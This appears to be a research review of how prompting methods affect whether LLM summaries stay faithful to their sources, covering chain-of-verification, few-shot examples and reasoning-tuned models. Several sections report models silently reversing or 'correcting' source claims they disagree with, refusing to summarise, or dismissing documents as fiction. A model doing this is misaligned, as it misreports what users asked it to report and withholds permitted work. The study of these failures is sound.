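On how-to articles, the plain prompt did slightly better on both metrics and with the raters. On tables, the raters preferred the selected drafts, but the plain prompt did slightly better on both metrics. The only large conflict is on scientific papers, where the AlignScore result is probably due to a processing or scoring fault.

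The remaining differences are small and point in different directions, which suggests that rubric selection did little to change faithfulness. The test may not have been fair, though. Yuan and Zhang say they sampled the drafts with some randomness, but they also report a temperature of zero for all configurations, at which a model picks its most likely next token each time. If they used that setting for the drafts too, the three drafts would have been nearly identical and the judge would have had little to choose from.

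### Asking the model to revise

*Iterative refinement* starts with one draft and revises it in rounds. In Yuan and Zhang's version, an evaluator reads the document and the draft, gives a score from 1 to 5, and suggests, with evidence, what to add, remove, rephrase or shorten. A second prompt instructs the model to apply the suggestions but ignore any that would introduce a hallucination. The rounds end when the evaluator gives a 5 and suggests no changes, or when the system reaches a set limit.

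A model that has the document at every step should be able to catch contradictions. But the feedback can also include requests for additions, and a model that missed an error while writing may miss it again while evaluating. If the evaluation is too lenient, revision might stop immediately, or the suggestions might focus on style and coverage.

Iterative refinement shows no faithfulness benefit in the automatic scores. Without the suspect results for scientific papers, and with the column labels corrected, it averages 67.8 on AlignScore, compared with 70.6 for the plain prompt, and 30.3 on SummaC, compared with 32.5. Extra rewording can't easily explain these gaps, because the refined summaries used slightly less new wording than the plain ones. They were somewhat longer, at 32% of the source's length rather than 29%. The score differences are small for such unreliable metrics, and the human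 raters did not assess any refined summaries.

Liu and colleagues found that human-written summaries were still more faithful than those from newer models prompted to correct themselves.

### Checking a draft with separate questions

Chain-of-verification turns a general request to find mistakes into specific questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested several versions with Llama 65B, an older model from Meta. They scored biographies with FActScore, which estimates the share of a text's claims supported by retrieved evidence.

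| Version | How the model checks its draft | FActScore | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | It doesn't | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Joint | Writes and answers the questions in one pass, with the draft in view | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Factored | Answers each question in a separate prompt, without the draft | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| Factor and revise | Does the same, then compares each answer with the draft | 71.4 | 12.3 |

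Multiplying the two averages gives rough estimates of about 9.3 supported facts and 7.3 unsupported ones in the original biographies, and about 8.8 and 3.5 with the full procedure. Most of what disappeared was unsupported, so the higher score did not come simply from writing less. On a test that asked for lists of people from a given profession and city, a version that answered all the questions together, without the draft, cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68. It also cut the number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38, a larger proportional loss than in the biographies.

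Hiding the draft helps because a model tends to repeat errors from a draft in its prompt. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago, and the final list leaves her out. Across the lists, about 17% of the names in Llama's drafts were correct, compared with about 70% of its answers to the individual checking questions.

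Open questions, such as "How long will the repairs take?", are better checks than yes-or-no questions, such as "Will the repairs take six months?" On a harder set of lists, open questions gave a precision of 0.22, compared with 0.19 for yes-or-no questions, and ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained.

More reasoning without a check did not have the same effect. When Dhuliawala and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the biography prompt for Llama 2, the model's FActScore was 41.1, compared with 41.3 without the phrase. The two experiments used different models, so we can't compare reasoning and verification exactly.

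All of these tests were closed-book, so the models answered from memory without a source document. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that chain-of-verification may confirm incorrect answers when the model has no external data. When a model checks a summary, even a correct answer from memory can be a problem. If a draft adds that Turku is in Finland, the model might ask which country Turku is in, answer "Finland" and approve the addition. To test faithfulness, the model would have to answer from the notice alone and treat a missing answer as a reason to remove the claim.

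The checking prompt should therefore include the document but not the draft. The results on biographies make this design promising, but they don't show how well it works on summaries. In Islam and Oussalah's summarization tests, few-shot prompting did better than chain-of-verification in most domains.

### The cost in model calls

Most of these methods require several times as many model calls as a plain summary. The table counts each draft as one call, even when a provider can return several drafts from a single request.

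| Method | Calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Rubric selection | One per draft, plus one for the judge | 4 with three drafts |
| Universal self-consistency | One per draft, plus one to select | 9 with eight drafts |
| Atomic self-consistency | One per draft, plus one to merge | 51 with fifty drafts |
| Iterative refinement | One for the draft, plus up to two per round | Up to 7 with three rounds |
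| Chain-of-verification, factored | One per question, plus three | 13 with ten questions |
| Chain-of-verification, factor and revise | Two per question, plus three | 23 with ten questions |

Extra drafts don't always improve the result. Chen and colleagues saw no further gain on TV transcripts after five drafts, and accuracy on GSM8K fell between eight and sixteen. They suggest this is because the model handles longer prompts less well and counts imperfectly. With atomic self-consistency, performance levelled off after about 20 drafts.

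For long documents, counting calls can also underestimate the computation required. Checking ten claims against a 6,500-token paper in separate prompts means processing about 65,000 tokens of source text, not including the draft or the final revision. A system could send only the relevant passage with each question, but then the check might miss a condition stated elsewhere in the paper.

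## What do worked examples in the prompt do to faithfulness?

Few-shot prompting needs only one model call, but it makes the prompt longer. The model tends to imitate the example summaries and can pick up their length and tone, how much of the source they keep, and how strictly they stick to it.

Suppose a prompt for summarising the Turku library notice includes this invented example:

> Article: Tampere's swimming pool will close on Friday. Workers need to replace a pump.
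>
> Summary: Tampere's much-loved pool is closing for the second time this year.

A model could learn from this example to write one short sentence, which is useful. But it could also learn to make claims that the article doesn't support. It might add colour and call the library "much-loved", or copy a detail from the example and write that the library is closing for the second time this year.

Examples can teach a model how long a summary should be, which can raise overlap scores without making the summary more faithful. Suppose a reference summary has 20 words. A 60-word summary that contains 15 of them has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.75, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.375. A 20-word summary that contains only 10 of them scores 0.5. In the chats that Yuan and Zhang used, the human-written summaries average about a fifth of the length of the conversation, while GPT-4.1's summaries without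 examples were about 64% as long as the chats. When Yuan and Zhang added two examples to the plain prompt, ROUGE for chats rose from 26.9 to 31.6, the largest gain among the eight document types.

### Reference summaries that add to their sources

Researchers often take their examples from the same datasets they use for testing, and many of the reference summaries in those datasets are unfaithful. XSum, where more than three-quarters of the references contain hallucinations, is the best-known case. XL-Sum, a larger collection of BBC articles in 44 languages, has the same problem to a lesser degree. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) reports that 37.37% of the English summaries its reviewers checked contained information that readers could not infer from the article.

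This happens because of how these datasets were built. The XSum "summary" is the sentence a BBC journalist wrote to introduce the article, so the rest of the article may not repeat what it says. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The reference summary gives the election year, 2016, but the article doesn't. A GPT model trained on XSum also correctly added "2016", but in the same sentence it invented a Conservative MP called "Zac Goldwin" who wanted to be Labour's candidate. The model was trained on about 200,000 articles, so this result doesn't show that a few examples in a prompt would have the same effect.

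*Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced SumCoT, compares dataset reference summaries with summaries written to cover a document's key elements. The dataset references often had more new wording but were somewhat less factually correct. A researcher who measured only novelty could mistake those errors for skilful rewriting.

Odabaşı and Biricik (2025), in *Unraveling the Capabilities of Language Models in News Summarization*, examined CNN/DM, XSum and a third news collection, Newsroom, and found cruder faults. Some summaries were longer than their articles, some were empty, and some articles had missing passages. They also found that about 77% of the words in CNN/DM reference summaries come from the articles. Examples from CNN/DM might therefore encourage a model to copy, which tends to raise faithfulness scores, while examples from XSum might encourage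 it to add information that isn't in the article.

### Copied details and copied habits

Few studies seem to directly measure leakage, where details from an example end up in the summary of another document. One way to measure it is to count the names, dates and numbers in each output that appear in an example but not in the source.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 far more examples than usual. The Decoder's *Hundreds of examples in prompts can significantly boost LLM performance, study finds* reports that the model sometimes invented dates and times in its news summaries, although these did not appear in the examples. The model may have learned that a news summary usually includes a date, then made one up when the article had none.

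That explanation is a guess, but something similar happens without examples. SumCoT prompts a model to extract the dates in a document, and *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models* reports that models often fail to notice when there are none and give false ones. A check for details leaked from examples would miss these errors, because the false dates don't come from examples.

### Two examples with GPT-4.1

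In Yuan and Zhang's study, adding two worked examples to the plain prompt raised its average ROUGE score from 19.2 to 21.6 and its average SummaC score from 34.1 to 35.3, but lowered its average AlignScore from 72.2 to 57.6. The table shows each score without and with examples, with the mislabelled columns in the zero-shot faithfulness results corrected.

| Documents | ROUGE | SummaC | AlignScore |
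|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 21.0 → 23.3 | 45.5 → 43.4 | 83.5 → 26.1 |
| Novels | 17.5 → 19.3 | 41.1 → 39.0 | 72.4 → 66.6 |
| News articles | 21.3 → 23.4 | 33.8 → 35.6 | 45.6 → 47.1 |
| Groups of news stories | 19.8 → 20.2 | 38.4 → 37.0 | 40.7 → 18.9 |
| Reddit posts | 12.8 → 16.1 | 25.2 → 32.2 | 56.3 → 29.4 |
| Chats | 26.9 → 31.6 | 26.8 → 29.0 | 86.8 → 85.1 |
| Tables | 18.0 → 20.0 | 27.4 → 27.6 | 98.4 → 98.5 |
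| How-to articles | 16.8 → 19.2 | 34.8 → 38.4 | 93.8 → 89.1 |

ROUGE rose for every type of document, as expected if the model was imitating the references. The two faithfulness metrics can move in opposite directions because only AlignScore can combine support from several source sentences.

Suppose that, without examples, a model writes "The library will close on Monday for about six weeks." The notice supports this, but it gives the day and the duration in separate sentences. SummaC might score the summary at 0.10 and AlignScore at 0.95. With examples, the model writes "The library will close on Monday. Readers are furious." Both metrics might give the first sentence 0.98 and the second, which the notice doesn't support, 0.02. The average would be 0.50, so SummaC would rise and AlignScore would fall. The fall is correct here because the new summary is less faithful, but harmless changes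 can also lower AlignScore sharply.

Scientific papers, Reddit posts and groups of news stories account for 91% of the fall in AlignScore. Scores for the other five document types fell by only about 2 points on average.

The fall on scientific papers is probably not real. SummaC dropped by only 2 points, and most reasoning strategies had similarly implausible AlignScores on these papers even without examples. The fall on groups of news stories is also doubtful. With examples, the other 11 systems all scored between 37 and 51 on these documents. Self-consistency, which uses the plain prompt's instructions to write its drafts, hardly changed (39.7 without examples and 40.5 with them).

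The Reddit result is harder to dismiss because GPT-5 shows the same pattern. Its SummaC score on Reddit posts rose from 27.4 to 34.4 while its AlignScore fell from 56.3 to 21.4. The examples may have changed how both models wrote, since reference summaries of these posts are about 7% as long as the posts, compared with 26% for GPT-4.1's summaries without examples. But Yuan and Zhang report length and rewording only for summaries written without examples, and their human raters didn't assess any Reddit posts, so it isn't clear which metric is more accurate here.

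The choice of metric can change the conclusion of a study like this. Adding examples moved the plain prompt from first to last among the nine GPT-4.1 prompts on AlignScore, but left it first on SummaC.

### Smaller models, and a conflict between people and a judge

Odabaşı and Biricik tested 20 models on up to 1,000 articles from each of three news collections, first with no examples and then with three. They chose the examples by hand and removed misleading extra information from some of the reference summaries. The large models, from OpenAI and Google, did about as well with examples as without. Many of the smaller ones got worse, which Odabaşı and Biricik blame on the poor quality of the references.

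Bad examples don't explain the decline well, because the researchers had picked and cleaned the examples themselves. Much of the decline came from models that wrote nothing. With examples, Gemma-7B gave an empty answer for 580 of 827 CNN/DM articles, and its ROUGE-L score fell from 0.193 to 0.056. An empty answer is useless but not unfaithful, and a bad example would be more likely to teach a model to write a bad summary than to write none.

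Their faithfulness ratings are mixed. The table shows the published scores averaged over the 17 smaller models. Claude 3 Sonnet assigned the scores on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Articles | Human raters, no examples | Human raters, three examples | LLM judge, no examples | LLM judge, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Newsroom | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| XSum | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

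People rated the summaries more faithful when the prompt included examples, but the judge rated them less faithful. Neither result is strong. Each model's human score comes from only five ratings per collection and setting, and the raters saw different articles in the two settings, so one easy article could raise the scores of all 17 models. The rated articles probably weren't typical either. When the prompt included examples, Gemma-7B left 893 of 938 XSum summaries blank, yet people gave it an average faithfulness score of 3.0.

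For the large models, examples seem to have changed the wording more than the accuracy. On CNN/DM, GPT-4's ROUGE-L score rose from 0.164 without examples to 0.195 with them, while human raters scored its faithfulness 5.0 in both cases. Because 5.0 is the top of the scale, the ratings couldn't have shown an improvement.

*Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (2023), a study of fact-checking, offers clearer support for examples. A model summarised web documents to help answer a particular question, and people sorted the summaries into four classes, from faithful to completely wrong. Few-shot prompting substantially reduced hallucinations, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the annotators' agreement was only 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Islam and Oussalah's results also favour few-shot prompting in most domains.

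These results don't necessarily conflict with the worry about bad references. Examples whose summaries stay close to their documents could make a model more careful, while examples from XSum could make it less careful. To test this directly, researchers could give a model the same examples with and without their unsupported details.

### How many examples, and which ones?

*Reasoning or Not* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 examples on three collections of conversations and chose the number that gave the best ROUGE and BERTScore results for each collection.

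| Conversations | Best number of examples | Approximate tokens the examples add |
|---|---|---|
| Online chats (SAMSum) | 10 | 1,200 |
| Everyday spoken dialogues (DialogSum) | 20 | 3,100 |
| Chinese customer service (CSDS) | 5 | 2,400 |

These numbers are therefore the best for imitating the reference summaries, but may not be the best for faithfulness. The test also had no condition without examples, so it can't show whether examples helped at all. For DialogSum, the best number was the highest one tested, so more examples might have scored higher.

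Jin and colleagues used no examples for a fourth collection, of meeting transcripts, because the transcripts were too long. A transcript averages about 9,000 tokens, so five examples would have added about 45,000 tokens to the prompt.

More examples don't always raise scores, even when they fit in the prompt. The Decoder reports that Gemini 1.5's performance on XSum improved with up to 50 examples and then declined, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. If the reference summaries contain unsupported details, more examples also give the model more chances to learn to add such details, though the experiment didn't test this.

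Research on how to choose examples has mostly had goals other than faithfulness. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) compares methods that select examples for their relevance to the new input, their diversity or their difficulty, using 18 datasets that include summarization. None of these criteria excludes a relevant example whose summary contains an invented date. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024) says it did not explore the number of examples enough, and suggests that examples could help models stay faithful to a source.

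A prompt writer can check every claim in an example summary against its document. It might also help to include an unfaithful summary with its errors marked. Tamber and colleagues found that such examples made an LLM judge much more accurate, but a model that writes summaries may not benefit in the same way.

### Examples for reasoning-tuned models

Yuan and Zhang write that reasoning-tuned models are equally or slightly more faithful when given two examples. Their SummaC scores support this, but their AlignScores don't.

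| Model | ROUGE | SummaC | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.5 → 17.2 | 32.8 → 33.3 | 69.6 → 63.4 |
| GPT-5 | 17.0 → 18.4 | 34.5 → 35.9 | 72.9 → 70.0 |

(The table leaves out o1 because its two-shot row repeats six scores from the chain-of-thought row.)

The scores of o3 and GPT-5 changed in the same directions as those of GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt, but their AlignScores fell less. Most of that difference comes from scientific papers, where o3 and GPT-5 still scored about 85 with examples. Without those papers, AlignScore fell by 8.5 points for GPT-4.1, 6.7 for o3 and 2.4 for GPT-5. GPT-5's average changed little because large changes on different types of text partly offset each other. With the zero-shot labels corrected, its AlignScore rose from 35.3 to 62.8 on news articles and fell from 92.7 to 74.4 on how-to articles, in addition to its steep fall on Reddit posts.

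The best number of examples may also differ for reasoning-tuned models. Jin and colleagues chose their numbers with GPT-4o, which is not reasoning-tuned, then used them for every model in their main comparison. A reasoning-tuned model might have done better with fewer examples or none.

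## What happens when the source contradicts what the model believes?

Suppose an article states that Turku is the capital of Finland. A faithful summary has to repeat that, even though a language model has learned from many other texts that the capital is Helsinki. When a document agrees with what a model has learned, the model can write a correct summary from the document or from memory, and the result looks the same. When the two disagree, only a summary that comes from the document is faithful, which makes this the sharpest test. ("Believes" is shorthand here for what a model would answer without the document.)

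Researchers call this a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from contradictions between documents and from inconsistencies within a model's own knowledge. Context-memory conflicts matter to anyone who needs to know what a mistaken source contains, such as a fact-checker, or a doctor reading notes of what a patient reported.

### Documents that differ in one claim

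Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, built 940 pairs of documents to measure the problem. Each document is about 264 words long and announces the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The two documents in a pair share a template, but one reaches a conclusion that a model should accept and the other reaches one it should reject. For example, the documents in one pair disagree on whether infants should sleep on their backs or their stomachs, and those in another disagree on the integral of x³.

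Of the 940 pairs, 386 cover safety topics (health and science misinformation, and stereotypes) and 248 cover plain facts and mathematics. The other 306 cover contested questions on which a model should have no firm view, such as whether the multiverse is a scientific idea.

A language model judged each summary "faithful" or "unfaithful". On a sample of 100 outputs, all its verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators. The judging rules are strict, as these invented summaries of the stomach-sleeping document show.

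| Output | Category | Counts as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Faithful | Yes |
| A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. [Note: this contradicts medical advice.] | Open disclaimer | Yes |
| A large study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Hedging | No |
| A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. However, they should sleep on their backs. | Appended correction | No |
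| A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs. | Silent inversion | No |
| I can't summarise this document. | Refusal | No |

Two further categories cover summaries that insert words such as "falsely", and summaries that treat the document as fiction, satire or a thought experiment.

The main measure is a gap:

gap = (% of faithful summaries when the claim is agreeable) − (% of faithful summaries when it is disagreeable)

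With a plain prompt, Llama-3.1-70B summarised 95.7% of the agreeable documents faithfully and 69.6% of the disagreeable ones, a gap of 26.1 percentage points. In 276 of the 940 pairs, only the summary of the agreeable document was faithful, and in 30 pairs only the summary of the disagreeable one was.

All 22 model checkpoints (saved versions, some from different stages of one model's training) had a positive gap with the plain prompt, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. The gap averaged 30.7 points on safety topics, 16.8 on facts and mathematics, and about zero on contested questions, so the models could summarise the template well enough when they had no strong view of the claim. On safety topics, the disagreeable claim is often more offensive as well as less believable. The gap there may therefore partly reflect reluctance to repeat the claim, which makes the mathematics pairs a cleaner test of disbelief.

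The gap grew most during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For Tulu-3 70B, it rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points at that stage. Safety training explains only part of the gap. Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models with and without safety data. Removing the data reduced the final gap on safety topics from 40.4 to 32.9 points but raised it on facts and mathematics from 20.8 to 25.0.

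### What written reasoning changed

The reasoning prompt was an instruction to "think step by step about what the document claims" and to write that reasoning before the summary. It therefore tests chain of thought more directly than Yuan and Zhang's prompt, which kept the steps internal. The table gives the percentage of faithful summaries for five of the checkpoints.

| Model | Plain, agreeable | Plain, disagreeable | Gap | Reasoning, agreeable | Reasoning, disagreeable | Gap |
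|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.7 | 69.6 | 26.1 | 95.0 | 54.3 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 83.2 | 15.8 | 96.3 | 71.6 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 78.6 | 20.5 | 98.3 | 77.2 | 21.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B, after preference training | 96.7 | 65.5 | 31.2 | 95.7 | 69.6 | 26.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 66.7 | 32.3 | 42.4 | 10.3 | 32.1 |

Reasoning widened the gap for 17 checkpoints and narrowed it for five. Six of the 17 increases were smaller than 1.5 points, which is too small to mean much with 940 pairs. Claude's gap barely changed, but only because its summaries became far less faithful for both kinds of document.

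Reasoning widened the gap mainly on facts and mathematics. The average of the published gaps across all 22 checkpoints rose from about 17 to 27 points on those topics, but only from about 31 to 32 on safety topics. A plausible reason is that a model working through an integral discovers the document's error. In about 18% of GPT-4o's reasoning on false mathematical claims, the model solved the problem itself and reported its own answer.

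Much of the apparent harm also depends on whether "a study claims" is an acceptable way to report a study. Zahraei and colleagues count both that phrase and "according to the document" as hedging, because the document presents its conclusion as confirmed. Many editors would accept both phrases, and some would prefer them. The next table uses data from the paper's appendix to recalculate the results for disagreeable documents, adding hedged summaries to the faithful ones.

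| Model | Strict rule, plain → reasoning | Hedges accepted, plain → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 70B, before preference training | 92.9 → 79.3 | 96.4 → 97.8 |
| Tulu-3 70B, after preference training | 65.5 → 69.6 | 69.1 → 82.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B, before preference training | 86.6 → 77.3 | 94.6 → 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 → 77.2 | 84.6 → 86.8 |

For these four, reasoning looks harmful or mixed under the strict rule and helpful under the looser one. The wording of the reasoning prompt may have encouraged hedging, since it includes the word "claims" and the plain prompt doesn't.

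Reasoning also made silent reversals rarer. These are among the worst errors because, unlike hedges or corrections, they are invisible to a reader who doesn't open the source document. After preference training, Tulu-3 70B silently reversed 23.9% of the claims that contradicted its beliefs with the plain prompt and 11.1% with reasoning. On safety topics, reasoning cut Llama-3.1-70B's rate from 27.5% to 14.0%, even though it also made the model's summaries less often faithful overall.

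### Did an output limit distort Claude's result?

Hedging can't explain Claude's fall from 66.7% to 10.3%. When Claude reasoned, the judge classified 36.7% of its summaries of documents it disagreed with as treating the source as fiction or satire, and another 22.8% as appending corrections.

But Zahraei and colleagues limited Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek to 400 tokens of output, roughly 300 words, for the reasoning and summary combined. The judge was supposed to score only the summary and had no label for a missing one. If Claude's reasoning ran long, the limit could have cut off the summary, and the judge would still have had to choose a label. The paper doesn't report how many outputs hit the limit.

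Several results fit this explanation. Claude's rate also fell from 99.0% to 42.4% for agreeable claims, and from about 98% to 31% on the disagreeable side of contested questions. A conflict with Claude's beliefs can't easily explain either drop. Zahraei and colleagues could extract a chain of reasoning from only 837 of Claude's 940 outputs for disagreeable documents, compared with 938 for GPT-4o and all 940 for DeepSeek. Some of those 837 may also have cut-off summaries, because an output can contain reasoning and still stop too early.

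Other evidence suggests much of the fall is real. The published examples include complete summaries in which Claude calls the document fabricated. In 65.1% of the extracted chains, Claude argued that the source was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy and used this to justify not reporting the claim. The template itself may have prompted this, because it describes a huge study but gives almost no data. That would also explain the fall for agreeable claims.

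The direction of Claude's result is therefore believable, but its size isn't reliable until someone repeats the test with a higher token limit. Llama-3.1-70B's result is more reliable because the model had a limit of 512 tokens and its rate for documents that agreed with its beliefs hardly changed. Frequent cut-offs would have lowered that rate as well as the rate for documents that contradicted them.

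### Real health posts give the opposite result

Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. They cut the posts to at most 300 characters, so the posts averaged only 38 words. Reasoning made every model's summaries of these posts more faithful.

| Model | Unfaithful, plain prompt | Unfaithful, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.7% | 32.3% |
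| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 43.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.3% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 37.2% | 26.8% |
| **Average** | 40.9% | 30.5% |

How hedged summaries are counted matters again, but in the other direction. The models hedged 23% to 34% of their summaries with the plain prompt and 4% to 17% with reasoning. If hedged summaries count as faithful, the average unfaithful rate rises from 13.5% to 18.1% with reasoning. More than half of that rise comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which refused to summarize 10.7% of the posts with the plain prompt and 36.3% with reasoning, and a refusal is unhelpful but doesn't misreport the post.

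Under the strict rule, reasoning tends to make outputs less faithful to the study announcements and more faithful to the posts. Both results can reverse under the looser rule. The word "claims" in the prompt can't fully explain why hedging increased on the announcements, because hedging decreased on the posts.

Zahraei and colleagues describe the unfaithful rates as a lower bound on how often models override a source that contradicts their beliefs, but the rates could be too high because some of the errors may have nothing to do with the contradiction. The study can't separate out those errors because it has no versions of the posts that match the models' beliefs.

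### Answering questions from a contradicting document

*FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that question-answering performance fell by 9.7% to 29.9% when retrieved text contradicted what the models had learned. In *Task Matters* (2025), conflict lowered every model's performance on every kind of task that required knowledge. On questions meant to be answered from the passage, GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, at about 31 points, so newer models still have the problem. Neither result isolates the effect of reasoning.

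*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested eight model setups, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with built-in thinking on and off, on 200 factual questions. Half the questions were about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones, and each came with a document giving a plausible wrong answer. All the setups had to reason step by step. When the prompt told them to answer only from the document, they gave the document's answer 95% to 99% of the time and never gave the true one.

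This is strong evidence that written reasoning doesn't have to make a model depart from its source. But the false answers were ordinary, such as the wrong director for a film, and the study had no condition without step-by-step reasoning. The comparison of thinking on and off adds little evidence. Across all the study's instructions, including one to rely on the model's own knowledge, thinking raised the number of answers that followed the document from 286 to 298 for Gemini and lowered it from 284 to 262 for Claude.

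The written reasoning was also a poor guide to which answer a model would choose. Jeripity Venkata found 71 cases in which a model followed the document under one instruction and rejected it under another. With phrases such as "the document says" removed, the two chains of reasoning had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answer stayed the same and 0.140 for unrelated questions. In one case, a document wrongly described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude listed the same facts about his comets and his guitar teaching both times, but accepted the document under one instruction and rejected it under the other.

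In Zahraei and colleagues' study, the judge marked 81.3% of DeepSeek's chains for disagreeable documents as faithful reasoning that led to a faithful output, but only 71.6% of the summaries were faithful. The judge therefore labelled the reasoning faithful for at least 9.7% of outputs whose summaries were unfaithful.

Memory can also affect answers without any direct contradiction. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and replaced their people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the structure the same. All nine models did worse on reasoning questions about the invented versions when the answers depended on the replaced details. The models rarely gave the original article's answer, so they weren't simply reciting from memory. Familiar material seems to be easier to reason about, so a test on famous topics may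 overstate how well a model will handle a new contract or an unknown patient's record.

When a document supplies facts that don't conflict with the model's memory, reasoning appears to help or do no harm. Hu and colleagues asked models to tell similar scientists apart. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, DeepSeek made errors on 3.38% of questions without reasoning and on none with it. Claude's error rate fell from 0.17% to zero with more thinking. The other two model families made no errors at either setting.

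### Telling the model to report only the source

One possible remedy is to instruct the model to report only what the document states, without its "own knowledge, opinion, or judgment". Zahraei and colleagues tested this instruction on 15 checkpoints, but only with the plain prompt, so the results don't show whether it would offset the effects of reasoning.

Reasoning prompts usually improved faithfulness to documents that contradicted the model's beliefs. On these documents, faithfulness rose from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o, from 83.2% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 69.6% to 86.8% for Llama-3.1-70B. Claude improved less, from 66.7% to 75.5%. Its score rose by 27 points on mathematics but reached only 39.7% on stereotypes.

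Zahraei and colleagues write that the instruction made five checkpoints worse, but their table shows four declines and one unchanged score. One decline was only 0.3 points, or about three documents, but Tulu-3 8B lost 5.2 points and Gemma-3 12B lost 6.6.

They blame Gemma's decline on the loss of open disclaimers. With the plain prompt, Gemma sometimes reported a stereotype and added a separate note disagreeing with it, which counts as faithful. The new instruction forbade these disclaimers, and faithfulness on stereotypes fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. This explanation is incomplete, because the fall amounts to about 74 summaries and Gemma had written only about 60 open disclaimers across all topics. Removing a disclaimer also leaves the summary faithful unless the model changes the rest of it. The larger Gemma-3 27B used disclaimers more often, yet its faithfulness on stereotypes rose by 11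 points under the same instruction.

The instruction isn't reliable even for models that benefit from it. GPT-4o still summarised a document asserting that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous as saying that researchers had found no evidence for this. When Zahraei and colleagues had the models answer a question about each document instead of summarising it, a similar instruction to use only the document still left a gap of 24.0 points for GPT-4o and 29.2 for Claude. Jeripity Venkata's near-perfect results with such an instruction may therefore depend on that study's use of harmless facts.

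*FaithfulRAG* warns that methods that suppress a model's confidence in its own knowledge can make the model more likely to misinterpret the source document.

Zahraei and colleagues limit their standard to requests to report a source, so a model can still resist repeating dangerous claims in other contexts. If a user asks whether to drink bleach, the model should warn against it. If the user asks what an article about bleach recommends, the summary can state the recommendation and then add a clearly separate note that it is dangerous. The note adds to the source without being attributed to it.

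A better instruction might therefore ask the model to report the claim as written and put any disagreement in a separate note. Zahraei and colleagues didn't test such an instruction, but they repeated the preference training of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was always a faithful summary of a disagreeable document. This raised faithfulness on disagreeable documents from 74.1% to 86.7% and cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They didn't check whether the model had become less safe or less capable.

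## How do reasoning-tuned models compare with prompted reasoning?

Reasoning-tuned models learn to reason mostly on problems with checkable answers, such as math and coding problems, so it is unclear whether the training helps them report what a document contains.

Published results conflict. GPT-5 has the highest automatic faithfulness scores in Yuan and Zhang's comparison. On conversations, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B mostly score below similar models without reasoning training, and on one company's test, R1 misreported its sources almost four times as often as DeepSeek-V3. Most of these tests compare different models, which differ in more than how they reason. Tests that vary how long one model thinks come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning.

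### GPT-5, o3 and o1 against prompts for GPT-4.1

Yuan and Zhang gave the three reasoning-tuned models (o1, o3 and GPT-5) the same plain prompt as GPT-4.1 and set them to a medium level of reasoning. On average AlignScore, o3 and GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 with any of the eight reasoning strategies, and o1 beat it with every strategy except decomposition. But GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt nearly tied with GPT-5.

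The lead of reasoning-tuned models over prompted reasoning depends heavily on scientific papers, where most of the strategies had implausibly low AlignScores. The table also gives averages without those papers, newly calculated from the appendix after correcting its mislabelled columns.

| System | AlignScore | AlignScore without scientific papers | SummaC | SummaC without scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
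| GPT-5 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.5 | 32.5 |
| o3 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 32.8 | 30.0 |
| o1 | 65.7 | 70.6 | 33.7 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 72.2 | 70.6 | 34.1 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4.1, average of the eight strategies | 61.8 | 68.0 | 31.9 | 30.5 |

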